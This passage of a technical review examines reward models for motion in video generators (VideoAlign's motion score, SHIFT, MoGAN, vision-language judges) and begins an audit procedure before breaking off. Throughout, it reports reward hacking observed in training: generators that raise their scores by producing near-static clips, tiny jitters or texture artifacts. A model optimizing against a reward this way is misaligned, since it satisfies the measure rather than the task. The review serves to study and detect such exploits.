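A starting image still leaves some ambiguity. An object in midair could be small and close or large and far away, which would imply different heights and falling times. Comparing flow with a single reference video penalizes all the other correct answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on deliberately ambiguous scenes and generated 128 videos for each of 50 starting images. The falls they examined fitted some plausible height and distance, but the distribution of falling times was wrong for all 50 images. Training on individual reference videos had not taught the model the correct range of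 outcomes.

### Setting the target by prompt

A target for the amount of motion needs no matching reference video, but it should depend on the prompt. Stream4D uses the same target, 0.020, for every prompt. Two clips of a still life with m = 0.002 and 0.005 therefore get amount scores of 0.20 and 0.32, so the reward favors the clip with more motion. Two clips of a sprint with m = 0.035 and 0.050 get 0.32 and 0.01, so the reward favors the slower clip. Training would push the model to add motion to still lifes and slow down sprints.

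*EmoReward* varies the target of its activity term with the arousal level of the requested emotion, and drops the term if no level is supplied. But arousal is only a rough guide to speed, since a tense standoff may involve little movement and a calm cyclist may cross the whole frame.

A more direct option would be to generate several clips per prompt with the untuned model and use their median motion as the target. This would keep still scenes still, but it would also preserve the model's faults. For example, if the model generates sprinters who move at a jogging pace, the reward would reinforce that pace. Clips from stronger generators, like those that Fu and colleagues used as training examples, could supply better targets. The tuned model would have to match only the amount of motion in these clips, but the framing would need to be similar because a sprinter in a distant shot covers far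 fewer pixels per frame than one in a close-up.

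## Motion-quality models trained on human ratings, and vision-language judges

The right amount of motion depends on the prompt, the framing and the scene, which a person can judge at a glance. Some developers therefore train a model to predict human ratings of motion and use its predictions as the reward. This reward should penalize shake, bodies that lose their shape and motion too fast for the subject, because raters dislike all of them, but generators trained on it tend to produce videos with less motion.

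### How VideoAlign learns to score motion

VideoAlign's motion-quality score, MQ, is the main example. To train it, Liu, Liu and colleagues gave 16,000 prompts to 12 text-to-video generators and arranged the resulting 108,000 clips into 182,000 pairs (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, 2025). Each pair contains clips from two generators given the same prompt. Three annotators chose the better clip or declared a tie on each of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

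The criteria for motion quality in the guidelines were stability between frames, agreement with physical laws, harmonious movement, clean edges around moving things, and motion that is easy to make out. Liu and colleagues also tried to guard against stillness from the start. The guidelines favored clear movement over still scenes, and the instructions given to the scoring model with each clip call for a low motion score if the video is largely static.

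The scoring model is built on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, which is a network that processes images and text together. It receives two frames per second and returns a score r for each dimension. Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices with a Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one clip. With ties included, the probabilities are

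P(A better) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ·exp(r_B))

P(B better) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + θ·exp(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better).

The constant θ, set to 5, controls how likely ties are. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotators' choice. If clips A and B have equal scores, a tie has a probability of 2/3 and each clip wins with a probability of 1/6. If A scores 2 points higher, A wins with a probability of about 60% and B with less than 3%.

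Without the tie option, the model often gave clearly different scores to clips that annotators considered equal. During training, dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify these differences.

A separate benchmark has 26,500 pairs of clips, and people saw no difference in motion quality in roughly 59% of them. MQ picked the preferred clip in 74.7% of the other pairs. Counting ties, MQ was right 66% of the time, only 7 points better than calling every pair a tie.

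The sampling rate limits which faults MQ can detect. MQ receives only one frame in eight from a 16-frame-per-second clip, so it misses a shake that begins and ends between two sampled frames. Liu and colleagues also withheld the prompt from MQ so that a clip's motion score would not change with the prompt, but as a result MQ cannot account for how much movement the prompt called for.

### Why less motion can score higher

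Most of the rating criteria describe faults, which are less likely to appear in a clip that barely moves. Averaging the criteria can therefore favor a nearly still clip even when the rater penalizes its stillness. Suppose a rater scores six criteria from 0 to 10. A nearly still clip might get 2 for its amount of movement and 9 for everything else, an average of 7.8. A clip of a dancer with slightly distorted hands might get 9 for movement and 7 for everything else, an average of 7.3.

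The training pairs may add to the problem. The two clips in each pair come from different generators and differ in many ways besides motion, so the model was never trained to distinguish a clip from a slower version of the same clip.

Fu and colleagues observed the resulting exploit in training. When they tuned Wan2.1-1.3B on MQ, the reward rose while dynamic degree fell. This is direct evidence that training on a motion-quality score can reduce motion, but they show it only as curves from one run and did not ask people whether the lost motion was good.

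MQ also rose in some of the HPSv3 runs, where it was not part of the reward. The table shows FlowAWR with different numbers of example videos from other generators.

| Model | Dynamic degree | MQ |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Four examples in 1/2 of groups | 48.68 | −0.25 |
| Four examples in 1/6 of groups | 44.41 | −0.07 |
| Two examples in 1/6 of groups | 31.41 | 0.15 |
| No examples | 4.86 | 0.47 |

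Among these tuned models, the ones with less motion had higher MQ. They also had higher HPSv3 scores, so better-looking frames may explain part of the pattern. Losing motion doesn't guarantee a higher MQ, since Flash-GRPO's dynamic degree fell by 20 points and its MQ also fell slightly, to −0.43. VideoAlign's text-alignment score, which does have access to the prompt, barely changed, from −0.66 for the untuned model to −0.65 for the nearly motionless one.

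Using all of VideoAlign's scores together does not reliably solve the problem. Choi and colleagues did this and ended with a dynamic degree of 2.78. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but still substantial drop, from 58.6 to 41.6, on the much larger Wan2.1-14B.

Liu and colleagues found another kind of reward hacking in their experiments. One version of their preference-training method beat the untuned generator on MQ in 91% of comparisons but on text alignment in only 28%. They saw a similar pattern when they steered sampling with visual quality and MQ but not text alignment. These comparisons don't include dynamic degree, so they can't show whether the generator raised its MQ score by producing less motion.

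### Testing the score with held frames

Li and colleagues tested the preference for stillness more directly in their study of video editing. They took 120 edited videos from eight editing systems and made three versions of each with less motion but the same duration. "Hold-2" keeps every second frame and shows it twice, "hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen version repeats the first frame throughout. The last column below shows how often one of these three versions scored higher than the original.

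| VideoAlign score | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Altered version scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion quality (MQ) | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| Text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |
| Overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |

The frozen videos had the highest average MQ score, despite the explicit instruction to mark them down. Their text-alignment scores were lower here because of the missing motion, but not by enough to correct the overall score. This weakness was measured on altered videos, and Fu and colleagues' run suggests that training can exploit it.

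To check that people disagree with MQ, Li and colleagues collected 500 votes from 25 raters on 100 pairs of videos, made from 30 source videos. Hold-2, hold-4 and "borrowed motion" had 30 pairs each. For borrowed motion, they animated the original's first frame with the optical flow of an unrelated video. The other ten pairs were controls, each containing two genuine edits. The table also includes Li and colleagues' own motion-aware reward.

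| Original compared with | Votes for original | MQ agrees with majority | Motion-aware reward agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 | 96% | 20% | 90% |
| Hold-4 | 98% | 10% | 93% |
| Borrowed motion | 100% | 30% | 77% |
| Another genuine edit | 62% | 50% | 40% |

With 30 pairs per row, an agreement of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%, so the advantage over MQ on held frames is clear. The 62% preference in the control is compatible with chance, as expected. Ten control pairs are too few to judge how well either reward ranks ordinary edits.

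The 61% loss of motion in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning came from their appearance-and-consistency reward, not from MQ. When they optimized the starting noise of individual videos against the same reward, motion fell by 55%, though the videos matched the text better. Neither result shows a generator exploiting MQ.

The 61% also applies only to videos that started with genuine motion. Across all videos in that experiment, the loss was 28%. The group with genuine motion was probably very small. Li and colleagues report that their own reward preserved more motion on every source video in the group, with p = 0.016 on a one-sided sign test, which is what six wins out of six would give ((1/2)^6 ≈ 0.016).

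### Giving the reward model motion as an input

Li and colleagues built their motion-aware reward from a larger vision-language model that they had already trained on human ratings of edits. A simple classifier that used this model's internal features could distinguish originals from frozen videos with 96% accuracy, but managed only 53% for hold-2. They therefore added the differences between successive frames as an input:

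Δ_t = tanh(x_(t+1) − x_t)

Here x_t is the frame at time t, and tanh keeps large differences between −1 and 1.

They then trained the model to score originals above versions with held or frozen frames, and above versions with fake motion. To make fake motion, they shifted every frame by up to 6 pixels in each direction and rotated it by up to 2 degrees, with new random values each time. A third part of the training objective, the anchor, kept the new scores correlated with those of the earlier model. Removing one component at a time had these effects:

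| Version | Detects hold-2 | Rejects fake motion | Correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No fake-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The version without fake-motion examples detected every held video but did little better than chance at rejecting random shaking. Fixing the reward to catch stillness could therefore have made it vulnerable to shaking. The full reward also worked on some alterations it had not seen in training. It scored the original above the altered video in 95% of cases when the video was slowed fivefold, and in 91% when the middle was frozen.

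When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two editing systems on the full reward, motion increased by an average of 1% in one and 9% in the other, with the 9% measured on eight source videos. A simpler remedy was to keep the earlier reward and add a term for matching the source video's flow. This increased motion by 12% in fine-tuning and by 52% when they optimized the starting noise.

These figures show that motion remained, but not that all of it was good. Flicker changes the frame differences just as movement does, and none of the study's altered videos tests for it. The 77% agreement on borrowed motion also suggests that smooth but inappropriate movement is harder to detect than random shaking.

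### Grayscale input in LongCat-Video

LongCat-Video's developers tried to remove a different shortcut, their motion reward model's preference for certain colors. The model is based on VideoAlign and fine-tuned on their own annotations. They converted all its input to grayscale, both in training and in use. The validation loss then didn't start to rise until later in training, a sign of less overfitting.

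They also reduced the influence of small score differences by dividing each group's scores by the largest standard deviation among all groups in the batch, instead of by the group's own. For example, if the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the largest in the batch is 0.5, a clip that scores 0.05 above its group's average gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of 1. A slight preference for stillness would do less damage in such a group.

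Converting videos to grayscale prevents the generator from using color to raise its motion score, but it doesn't remove stillness, brightness flicker or shake. Even so, the developers credit this reward with counteracting stillness, whereas Fu and colleagues saw motion decline under VideoAlign's MQ. The rewards' different annotations may explain the contrast. People preferred LongCat-Video's motion to Wan2.2's in a comparison of the finished systems, but the systems differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the motion reward.

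### Tracking individual objects

Another fix is to give the scoring model the path of a particular object. *MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracks points on the object through every frame and estimates the camera's position and orientation. It then gives this information to a vision-language model along with 16 frames from the video. The tracks can reveal a wobble that happens between the sampled frames, and the camera data helps distinguish the object's motion from a camera pan.

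Zhan and colleagues collected ratings for 6,879 generated and real videos, with three annotators per video. The annotators rated whether the object kept its identity and shape, whether it moved without jumps or jitter, and whether its motion was physically plausible. They also marked the causes of any failures. The table shows rank correlations with these ratings on test videos.

| Evaluator | Object consistency | Motion continuity | Physical plausibility |
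|---|---|---|---|
| MotionInsight | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| One independent person | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

MotionInsight did almost as well as the independent person, while the general vision-language models did much worse. Showing more frames to a version without tracks didn't make up for their absence. Going from 16 to 64 frames lowered its correlation for object consistency from 0.51 to 0.41.

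The human ratings also provide an outside check on LongCat-Video. On 166 difficult prompts, it had the lowest average of nine generators on all three scales. Its object consistency was 1.3, compared with 4.7 for real videos. Training with the motion reward evidently did not prevent these faults, though this doesn't mean that the reward caused them.

MotionInsight would have a familiar gap as a reward, because none of its three scales measures the amount of motion. A person who stands almost still could score well on all three by keeping their shape, making no sudden jumps and breaking no physical laws. This follows from the scales' definitions, but nobody has reported a generator exploiting it. Zhan and colleagues warn that a generator could learn the evaluator's scoring patterns without improving its motion. They also think the method is less suitable for water, smoke and other things without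 clear boundaries, so a reward for such scenes would need another measure.

### Asking a vision-language model directly

A developer can also ask a general vision-language model about the motion instead of training a specialized model. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* does this for its motion-intensity reward. The model's answer depends on what it is asked, just as Ackermann and colleagues' ratings depended on their instructions, under which a clean still video got a middling score.

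Li and colleagues tested one such judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with held frames. It gave the original edits an average of 5.29 on a scale from 1 to 7, hold-2 5.38, hold-4 5.29 and frozen videos 3.71. It penalized a complete freeze but not a milder loss of motion, so a generator trained on such scores could reduce its motion considerably before the reward fell. Li and colleagues asked about overall quality, and a direct question about the amount of motion might work better. That question alone would not stop a generator from using camera movement or flicker to raise its score.

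UnifiedReward-Flex, a judge by Wang and colleagues, compares two clips at a time and adapts its criteria to the prompt. For example, it can add a category for action and physics when the prompt involves a lot of physical contact. Training generates six clips per prompt, which makes 15 pairs. Each clip's reward depends on the share of the other five clips it beats, both overall and on three standard categories.

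Wang and colleagues trained Wan2.1-14B with this judge and with two other reward models. UnifiedReward-Think also reasons about each comparison but uses a fixed list of criteria.

| Reward | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Temporal flickering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 58.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| VideoAlign | 41.6 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 58.3 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 70.8 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

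If the scores come from the usual five clips per prompt, each dynamic degree has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either VideoAlign's drop or UnifiedReward-Flex's gain. The cause of the gain is less certain, because Wang and colleagues built UnifiedReward-Flex by training UnifiedReward-Think further on reasoning examples from GPT-5.2, and that data could have helped as much as the adaptable criteria. The gain also depends on the generator. It was only 0.5 points on Wan2.2, which already had a dynamic degree of 80.0.

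The smoothness score doesn't suggest that the extra motion was jitter. But a smooth camera pan wouldn't lower the score, so the benchmark can't show how much of the gain came from moving objects.

Comparing clips in pairs also discards how much better one clip is than another. If six clips are almost identical but the judge ranks them consistently, their win rates are still 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A slight preference for calmer clips would have the same effect on training as a strong one. Running the held-frame test on a judge before training would reveal such a preference.

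## Motion rewards trained to tell real video from generated video

A developer can train a classifier to tell real clips from generated ones by their motion features, such as optical flow or the paths of tracked points, and then reward the generator for clips that the classifier labels as real. Real video serves as the standard for motion, so nobody has to rate clips or decide how much flow is enough. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a classifier called the discriminator.

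The reward is usually based on the classifier's logit, the number it computes before converting its answer into a probability. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated clips, the logit for a clip x is

r(x) = log(p_real(x) / p_gen(x)),

where p_real and p_gen measure how common the clip's motion features are in each group. Motion that is twice as common in real clips earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the generator then overproduces this motion until it is ten times as common in generated clips, the correct reward drops to log 0.1, or about −2.3. A fixed classifier would still give 0.69, which is why some developers retrain the classifier as the generator changes.

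This reward has no built-in preference for more motion, but it can acquire one if the real clips move more than the generated ones.

### SHIFT's two rewards

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of how such a reward behaves in training. Its reward was meant to prevent a loss of motion that occurs even without a reward. Fine-tuning SVD, a generator that animates a starting image, on about 4,000 real clips cut its dynamic degree from 67 to 33.

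Their short-term reward starts from the transport residual, the part of a pixel's brightness change that its estimated movement does not explain:

δ = I_t + u·I_x + v·I_y

Here I_t is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel, I_x and I_y are the brightness gradients, and (u, v) is the optical flow. The sliding wall from the flicker example has a gradient of 4, so δ = 20 + (−5)·4 = 0. If the wall stands still and flickers by 20 levels, δ is 20, provided the flow estimator does not register the flicker as motion. The original equation, from fluid dynamics, has another term for a fluid that thins as it spreads. Ye and colleagues dropped it because a surface doesn't get darker when the camera zooms in.

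Ye and colleagues report, without giving measurements, that minimizing the squared residual δ² directly gave blurry, static videos. Both faults follow from the formula. A frozen clip has no brightness change and no flow, so its residual is zero everywhere. Blur reduces the gradients, so errors in the flow add less to the residual. In the wall example, a flow error of one pixel adds 4 levels to the residual, but only 1 level if blur has reduced the gradient to 1 level per pixel.

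They therefore use a classifier, a vision transformer that takes a map of the residuals and a map of the flow estimator's confidence as input. Real videos have residuals too, because of changing light and camera noise, but their pattern differs from that of generated videos. To train the classifier, they had the untuned generator make four clips from the first frame of each real video, so the real and generated clips show the same scenes.

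The long-term reward uses a second classifier. A tracking network follows 1,024 randomly chosen points from the first frame to the last. The classifier receives each point's movement between frames, its visibility, the tracker's confidence, and how the area around the point matches later frames. Texture flicker can disturb the flow between two frames, but it is less likely to make many points appear to follow believable paths. Choosing new points each time also keeps the generator from improving motion only at the points being checked.

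### How SHIFT trains the generator

SHIFT uses the raw logit as the reward, clipped to a fixed range. If it used probabilities instead, two generated clips with logits of −5 and −7 would get rewards of 0.0067 and 0.0009, which differ by less than 0.006. SHIFT subtracts the average reward of the generated clips but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the difference would stay small. When Ye and colleagues tried probabilities, training effectively stalled.

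The generator then trains on its own clips and on real ones:

loss = (A/β)·(error on a generated clip) + (error on a real clip)

Both errors measure how well the generator predicts the noise added to a clip. A is the generated clip's advantage. The second term, the data anchor, is ordinary fine-tuning on real video. The temperature β controls how strongly the reward affects training. In the final runs, β is 100 and advantages cannot exceed 10, so a generated clip has at most a tenth of a real clip's weight.

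Two further measures are meant to prevent reward hacking. The first, noise alignment, adds the same amount of noise to the real and generated clips in each training step. High noise mainly affects coarse structure and motion, while low noise affects fine detail. If the noise levels differed, the reward could change the generator strongly at high noise while the anchor acted at a different level.

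The second measure is to retrain the classifiers on the generator's latest clips, with one classifier update per generator update. The reward comes from a slowly changing average of each classifier's weights, so it fluctuates less. The generator receives only a score for each clip, whereas in an ordinary GAN gradients pass from the classifier to the generator.

### What the generator exploited

The ablations add these parts one at a time. In the table, VBench motion is the average of the scores for dynamic degree, motion smoothness and temporal flickering. The motion score separately measures how much the clips move. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares features that a video-recognition network extracts from real and generated clips, and a lower FVD is better.

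| SVD | VBench appearance | VBench motion | VBench overall | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.68 | 85.89 | 84.41 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
| Short-term reward, ResNet classifier | 77.27 | 94.72 | 83.09 | 5.66 | 636.2 |
| Short-term reward, transformer classifier | 81.62 | 91.01 | 84.75 | 4.29 | 502.60 |
| + noise alignment | 82.53 | 87.18 | 84.08 | 3.75 | 472.20 |
| + noise alignment, retraining | 83.06 | 87.28 | 84.47 | 3.75 | 451.20 |
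| + noise alignment, long-term reward | 82.48 | 89.31 | 84.76 | 4.14 | 460.00 |
| + all three | 83.63 | 86.98 | 84.75 | 4.35 | 401.76 |

With the transformer classifier, the short-term reward alone raised VBench's motion average by 5 points but made appearance and FVD clearly worse, which is reward hacking observed in training. The average implies a dynamic degree of at least 73, because the other two scores in it cannot exceed 100. The motion score fell slightly, so more clips passed VBench's threshold even though the amount of motion did not increase.

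The overall score does not reveal the problem, because it is 84.75 for both this run and the full method. Appearance makes up two thirds of the score and motion one third, and the gain in motion offset the damage to appearance.

The generator exploited a ResNet classifier even more. This older type of image network builds its output from small patches, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the picture directly. Ye and colleagues think the generator raised the ResNet's reward with superficial texture artifacts. This explanation fits the loss of appearance, but they do not measure the artifacts separately. The transformer also has four times as many parameters, so the comparison does not show that relating distant parts directly made it harder to exploit.

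Adding the long-term reward to the version with noise alignment raised dynamic degree from 68.54 to 75.93. Ye and colleagues conclude that the long-term reward's tracks stopped the generator from using flicker to score well on the short-term reward. The motion score also rose, which supports their conclusion, but both measures can include camera movement. Appearance barely changed, so the tracks did not restore the lost visual quality.

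The benefit of retraining the classifiers is clearest in longer training. With both rewards and fixed classifiers, the overall score fell from 84.76 to 81.90 in two more epochs, while the reward on validation clips rose from −5.15 to −2.22 over the run. With retraining, the overall score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8 and the reward stopped rising. The flat reward is weak evidence on its own, because a retrained classifier can keep lowering its scores as the generator changes. Appearance and FVD are better evidence, and they also stayed close to the untuned model's.

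### How hard the reward can push

Temperature had a large effect on reward hacking. Ye and colleagues varied it using the short-term reward with noise alignment and a fixed classifier:

| β | Rise in reward over 9 epochs | FVD after 9 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 570 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 493 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 414 |

At β = 1, reward hacking became obvious after the fifth epoch. The appearance score fell from 83.39 to 81.25, and the VBench motion score fell from 88.09 to 83.14, below the untuned model's score. A motion reward can therefore keep rising after motion scores start to fall.

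The final runs used β = 100, which gave the reward the least influence of any setting tested. The reward probably had more influence in the ablation runs, where the same configuration had already reached an FVD of 472 by the seventh epoch. If so, a weak reward is not the only reason the full method stayed stable in the ablation.

### Preserving motion without adding much

The full method ended very close to the model it started from, on SVD and on the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2:

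| Generator | Training | VBench appearance | VBench motion | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | None | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
| | Fine-tuning on real clips | 85.07 | 76.09 | 2.69 | 322.81 |
| | SHIFT | 83.69 | 86.70 | 4.40 | 396.45 |
| Wan2.2 | None | 86.29 | 86.25 | 2.96 | 284.68 |
| | Fine-tuning on real clips | 87.14 | 83.34 | 1.94 | 151.44 |
| | SHIFT | 86.38 | 86.45 | 2.93 | 282.24 |

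SHIFT avoided the loss of motion that ordinary fine-tuning caused, but it added almost no motion. On SVD, the VBench motion score rose by 0.81 points. If all of that gain came from dynamic degree, the dynamic degree score would have risen by about 2.4 points, which would be within sampling error for a test of 246 clips, the size Choi and colleagues used for SkyReels.

SHIFT also lost most of the improvement from fine-tuning. On Wan2.2, fine-tuning on videos of melting, tearing and other deformation nearly halved FVD, whereas SHIFT hardly changed it. Ye and colleagues point out that FVD depends mostly on how individual frames look, so a lower value does not mean better motion. Still, a training run that barely altered the generator would produce much the same scores as SHIFT. That similarity is surprising because, at β = 100, SHIFT's loss consists mostly of the fine-tuning loss, which removed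 motion when used alone.

FlowGRPO, a policy-gradient method, reached a slightly higher motion score on SVD, 4.44, but took almost eight times as long per epoch. Ye and colleagues report no human ratings, but they scored the Wan2.2 clips with VisionReward. The model with the least motion, the fine-tuned one, again scored highest at 3.752, compared with 3.571 for SHIFT and 3.566 for the untuned model.

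### MoGAN's optical-flow discriminator

*MoGAN* (2025) used a discriminator for optical flow to add far more motion to a faster version of Wan2.1-1.3B, one that needs 3 sampling steps instead of 50. This version had been trained to imitate the original with a method called distribution matching, but its clips had less motion than the original's.

MoGAN's discriminator receives RAFT flow from 49 frames, with the horizontal movement, vertical movement and magnitude at each pixel. It consists of the first 16 layers of Wan2.1's own transformer, with new layers that turn their output into a score. The two networks train against each other with these losses:

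discriminator loss = g(−D(real flow)) + g(D(generated flow))

generator loss = g(−D(generated flow)), with g(x) = log(1 + e^x)

D is the discriminator's logit. The generator's loss falls as D rises for its own clips, so D serves as the motion reward. The gradient passes back through the discriminator, RAFT and the video decoder to the generator, and indicates how to change the flow at each pixel. This feedback is much more detailed than SHIFT's one score per clip, but it also lets the generator exploit the discriminator's mistakes more directly.

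Two safeguards limit this. Training on the motion reward alternates with further distribution matching, which keeps the generator close to the original 50-step model. A penalty also applies when tiny random changes to the flow alter the discriminator's score.

The table shows results on VBench and on VideoJAM-Bench, which has more difficult motion prompts:

| Wan2.1-1.3B | Dynamic degree, VBench | Smoothness, VBench | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-Bench |
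|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 83 | 98.0 | 85 |
| Distribution matching only, 3 steps | 73 | 98.8 | 81 |
| MoGAN, 3 steps | 96 | 98.6 | 98 |

People also preferred *MoGAN*'s motion. Five annotators rated each of 148 videos, and *MoGAN* won 56% of comparisons with the other 3-step model and lost 29%. Against the 50-step model, it won 52% and lost 38%. The advantage over the 3-step model is clear. The advantage over the 50-step model is about four standard errors if all 740 votes are independent, but only 1.8 if the five votes on each video always agree, and the true figure is probably in between.

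The developers also ran ablations that removed the safeguards. Without distribution matching, the generator exploited the discriminator with tiny jitters and noisy flow, and image quality dropped from 0.66 to 0.55. Sample frames show the jitters, which makes this one of the few reports of jitter as an exploit learned in training. VBench's motion scores would not have exposed it. Smoothness rose to 99.1, while dynamic degree fell to 35, presumably because the jitters were too small to cross the threshold. Removing the penalty for sensitivity to small flow changes lowered smoothness to 95.1 and dynamic degree to 86.

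MoGAN's larger gain over its starting point has several possible causes. Its developers selected 15,000 real clips for their lively motion, so the discriminator could learn to treat low flow as a sign of a generated clip. The discriminator also receives the flow magnitude, whereas SHIFT's short-term classifier receives only residuals and confidence. SHIFT's weak push on its generator may also contribute to the difference. MoGAN's developers do not separate camera motion from object motion, so some of the rise in dynamic degree could come from the camera.

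### What the discriminator compares

The discriminator's input determines which faults it can penalize. MoGAN also tested a discriminator that received video latents instead of flow. Dynamic degree reached only 85, and the clips were blurrier.

*AAD-1* (2026), which trains a generator to make each new part of a video in one step, shows a more extreme case. When the discriminator scored each frame separately, training produced completely static videos. The previous frame is already a realistic image, so the generator could score well by copying it. A discriminator that gave the video a single score but processed each frame without access to later ones led to erratic camera movement, excessive speed or shifts in color. So did one that had access to the whole video but scored its frames separately. The stable version had access to the whole video and gave it a single score.

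This is rare evidence from training of camera movement and excessive speed under an adversarial reward. But these discriminators judged the whole video, not just its motion, and only the static videos can be clearly explained as an exploit. The other faults could be due to unstable training.

The choice of fake examples matters too. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a flow discriminator using generated clips and flow with deliberately corrupted timing as fakes. They froze the discriminator and used it as a motion reward while training video generators to imitate specialized image generators. On Wan2.2-5B, this reward raised the average score on VBench-2.0, a successor to VBench, from 53.45 to 54.66.

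They report no reward hacking, but the generator had little opportunity for it because joint training lasted 200 iterations and the initial correction from the motion reward could not exceed 5% of the size of the velocity it adjusted. The category scores also do not show how much the clips moved. Training Li and colleagues' video-editing reward on held and shaken clips left it almost uncorrelated with the amount of motion (−0.10).

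### When retraining is not enough

Motion can still collapse when the reward model is retrained. Su and colleagues' fixed latent reward had cut dynamic degree to 27.78, and they also tried updating the reward model on the generator's current output. Their model scores latents rather than isolated motion features, so it also scores appearance.

Dynamic degree rose from 68.06 to 89.67 after 100 generator updates, then fell to 19.44 after another 450. A higher learning rate produced the same rise and fall. A developer who stopped at the peak would have reported a large gain in motion. Scores for consistency and smoothness improved as the clips became still.

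Su and colleagues trace the collapse to the generator's target score of 0.9. The retrained reward model gave both real and generated clips about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target and the reward kept pushing it at every step. Su and colleagues replaced the target with the score of a real clip for the same prompt, so the push stopped whenever the generated clip scored at least as high, which happened in 44% of steps.

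After 100 updates from the same partly trained model, 41 of 72 clips moved with the fixed target and 50 with the relative target, a difference that chance could explain. Adding a term that pulled the generated clip's features towards the real clip's raised the count to 59 in one run and 61 in another. With this term, the generator copies both camera and object motion from the real videos, so the gain depends on what those videos contain.

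Su and colleagues also identify a limit of training only on real and generated clips. The classifier can succeed by detecting harmless traces of the generator, and removing those traces does not make the motion better. A real clip can also be static or shaky. They therefore add poor real videos as negative examples:

reward-model loss = s(ℓ_gen − ℓ_good) + 0.5·s(ℓ_poor − ℓ_good), with s(x) = log(1 + e^x)

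Here ℓ is the model's logit for a generated, good real or poor real clip. The second term trains the model to rank good real video above poor real video and remains useful when generated clips become hard to distinguish from real ones. Su and colleagues do not test this term separately, so its effect on motion is unknown.

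## Checking whether a gain in motion is real

Most studies of motion rewards report gains in dynamic degree, which is computed from RAFT flow. If the reward is also computed from RAFT flow, dynamic degree measures nearly the same quantity that training raised, so an exploit that raises the reward will usually raise dynamic degree too.

Choi and colleagues' run on Wan2.1, in which dynamic degree recovered from 5.56 to 75.00, is the clearest example because their reward reuses most of VBench's rule. The result is still informative, since the training prompts came from a separate set of 48,998 and VBench compares frames twice as far apart as the reward does. It shows that the generator learned to produce fast-moving pixels for new prompts, and that the reward outweighed the pull of the other terms towards stillness. It doesn't show what moved, because a camera pan, a crawling texture and a running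 dog can all pass VBench's rule.

VideoAlign's motion quality score rose from 0.35 to 1.86, but it was also part of the training reward. VBench's remaining scores are more independent of the reward. *CAVC* (2026) lists the models behind six VBench scores, and only dynamic degree uses RAFT. But the other scores can be insensitive to changes in motion. In *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2026), selecting clips by how well they satisfied questions about the prompt and its motion raised dynamic degree from 23.0% to 44.9%, while the five other VBench scores barely changed.

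### An audit in six steps

A better check compares the tuned and untuned generators on the same new prompts, starting with cheap measurements and ending with human judgment.

#### 1. Measure the object part of the flow

Fitting the background's motion and subtracting it removes pans and much of the camera shake, leaving object flow. Both the amount of object flow and its share of the total matter, because the share also rises when camera motion falls. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, camera motion fell, so object flow's share rose even though its amount fell slightly. This step doesn't catch jitter, flicker or deformation, which remain in the object flow, and it can miss parallax for the same reason.

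#### 2. Track points over the whole clip

After tracking points on the subject and subtracting the background's motion, divide each point's net displacement by the length of its path:

straightness = |p_N − p_1| / Σ |p_(t+1) − p_t|

Here p_t is the point's position in frame t. Suppose a figure in an 81-frame clip walks 3 pixels to the right per frame while bobbing 1 pixel up or down on alternate frames. Each step is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 pixels long, so over 80 steps the path is 253 pixels, the net displacement is 240 pixels and the straightness is 0.95. A second figure jumps 3.16 pixels left and right on alternate frames. It has the same path length and average flow, but it ends where it started, so its straightness is 0.

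Some good motion also returns to its starting point. A child on a swing who moves 80 pixels each way, taking 16 frames per swing, might travel 400 pixels over the clip but end only 80 pixels from the start, for a straightness of 0.2. Over a shorter window of eight steps between turns, the swing scores 1, while the shaking figure still scores 0. However, shivering and drumming would look like jitter even in the shorter window.

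Straight paths don't guarantee a stable shape. *DynamicEval* (Babu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far the distance between neighboring points on an object departs from its moving average. If the distance alternates between 10 and 12 pixels, it departs from an average of about 11 by about 1 pixel. But if it grows steadily from 10 to 20 pixels over the clip, the average grows with it and the departure stays small, so a smoothly stretching face can pass. Trackers can also lose or confuse points on badly distorted objects, and Babu and colleagues warn that errors are possible on generated video in general.

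#### 3. Compare appearance at matched motion

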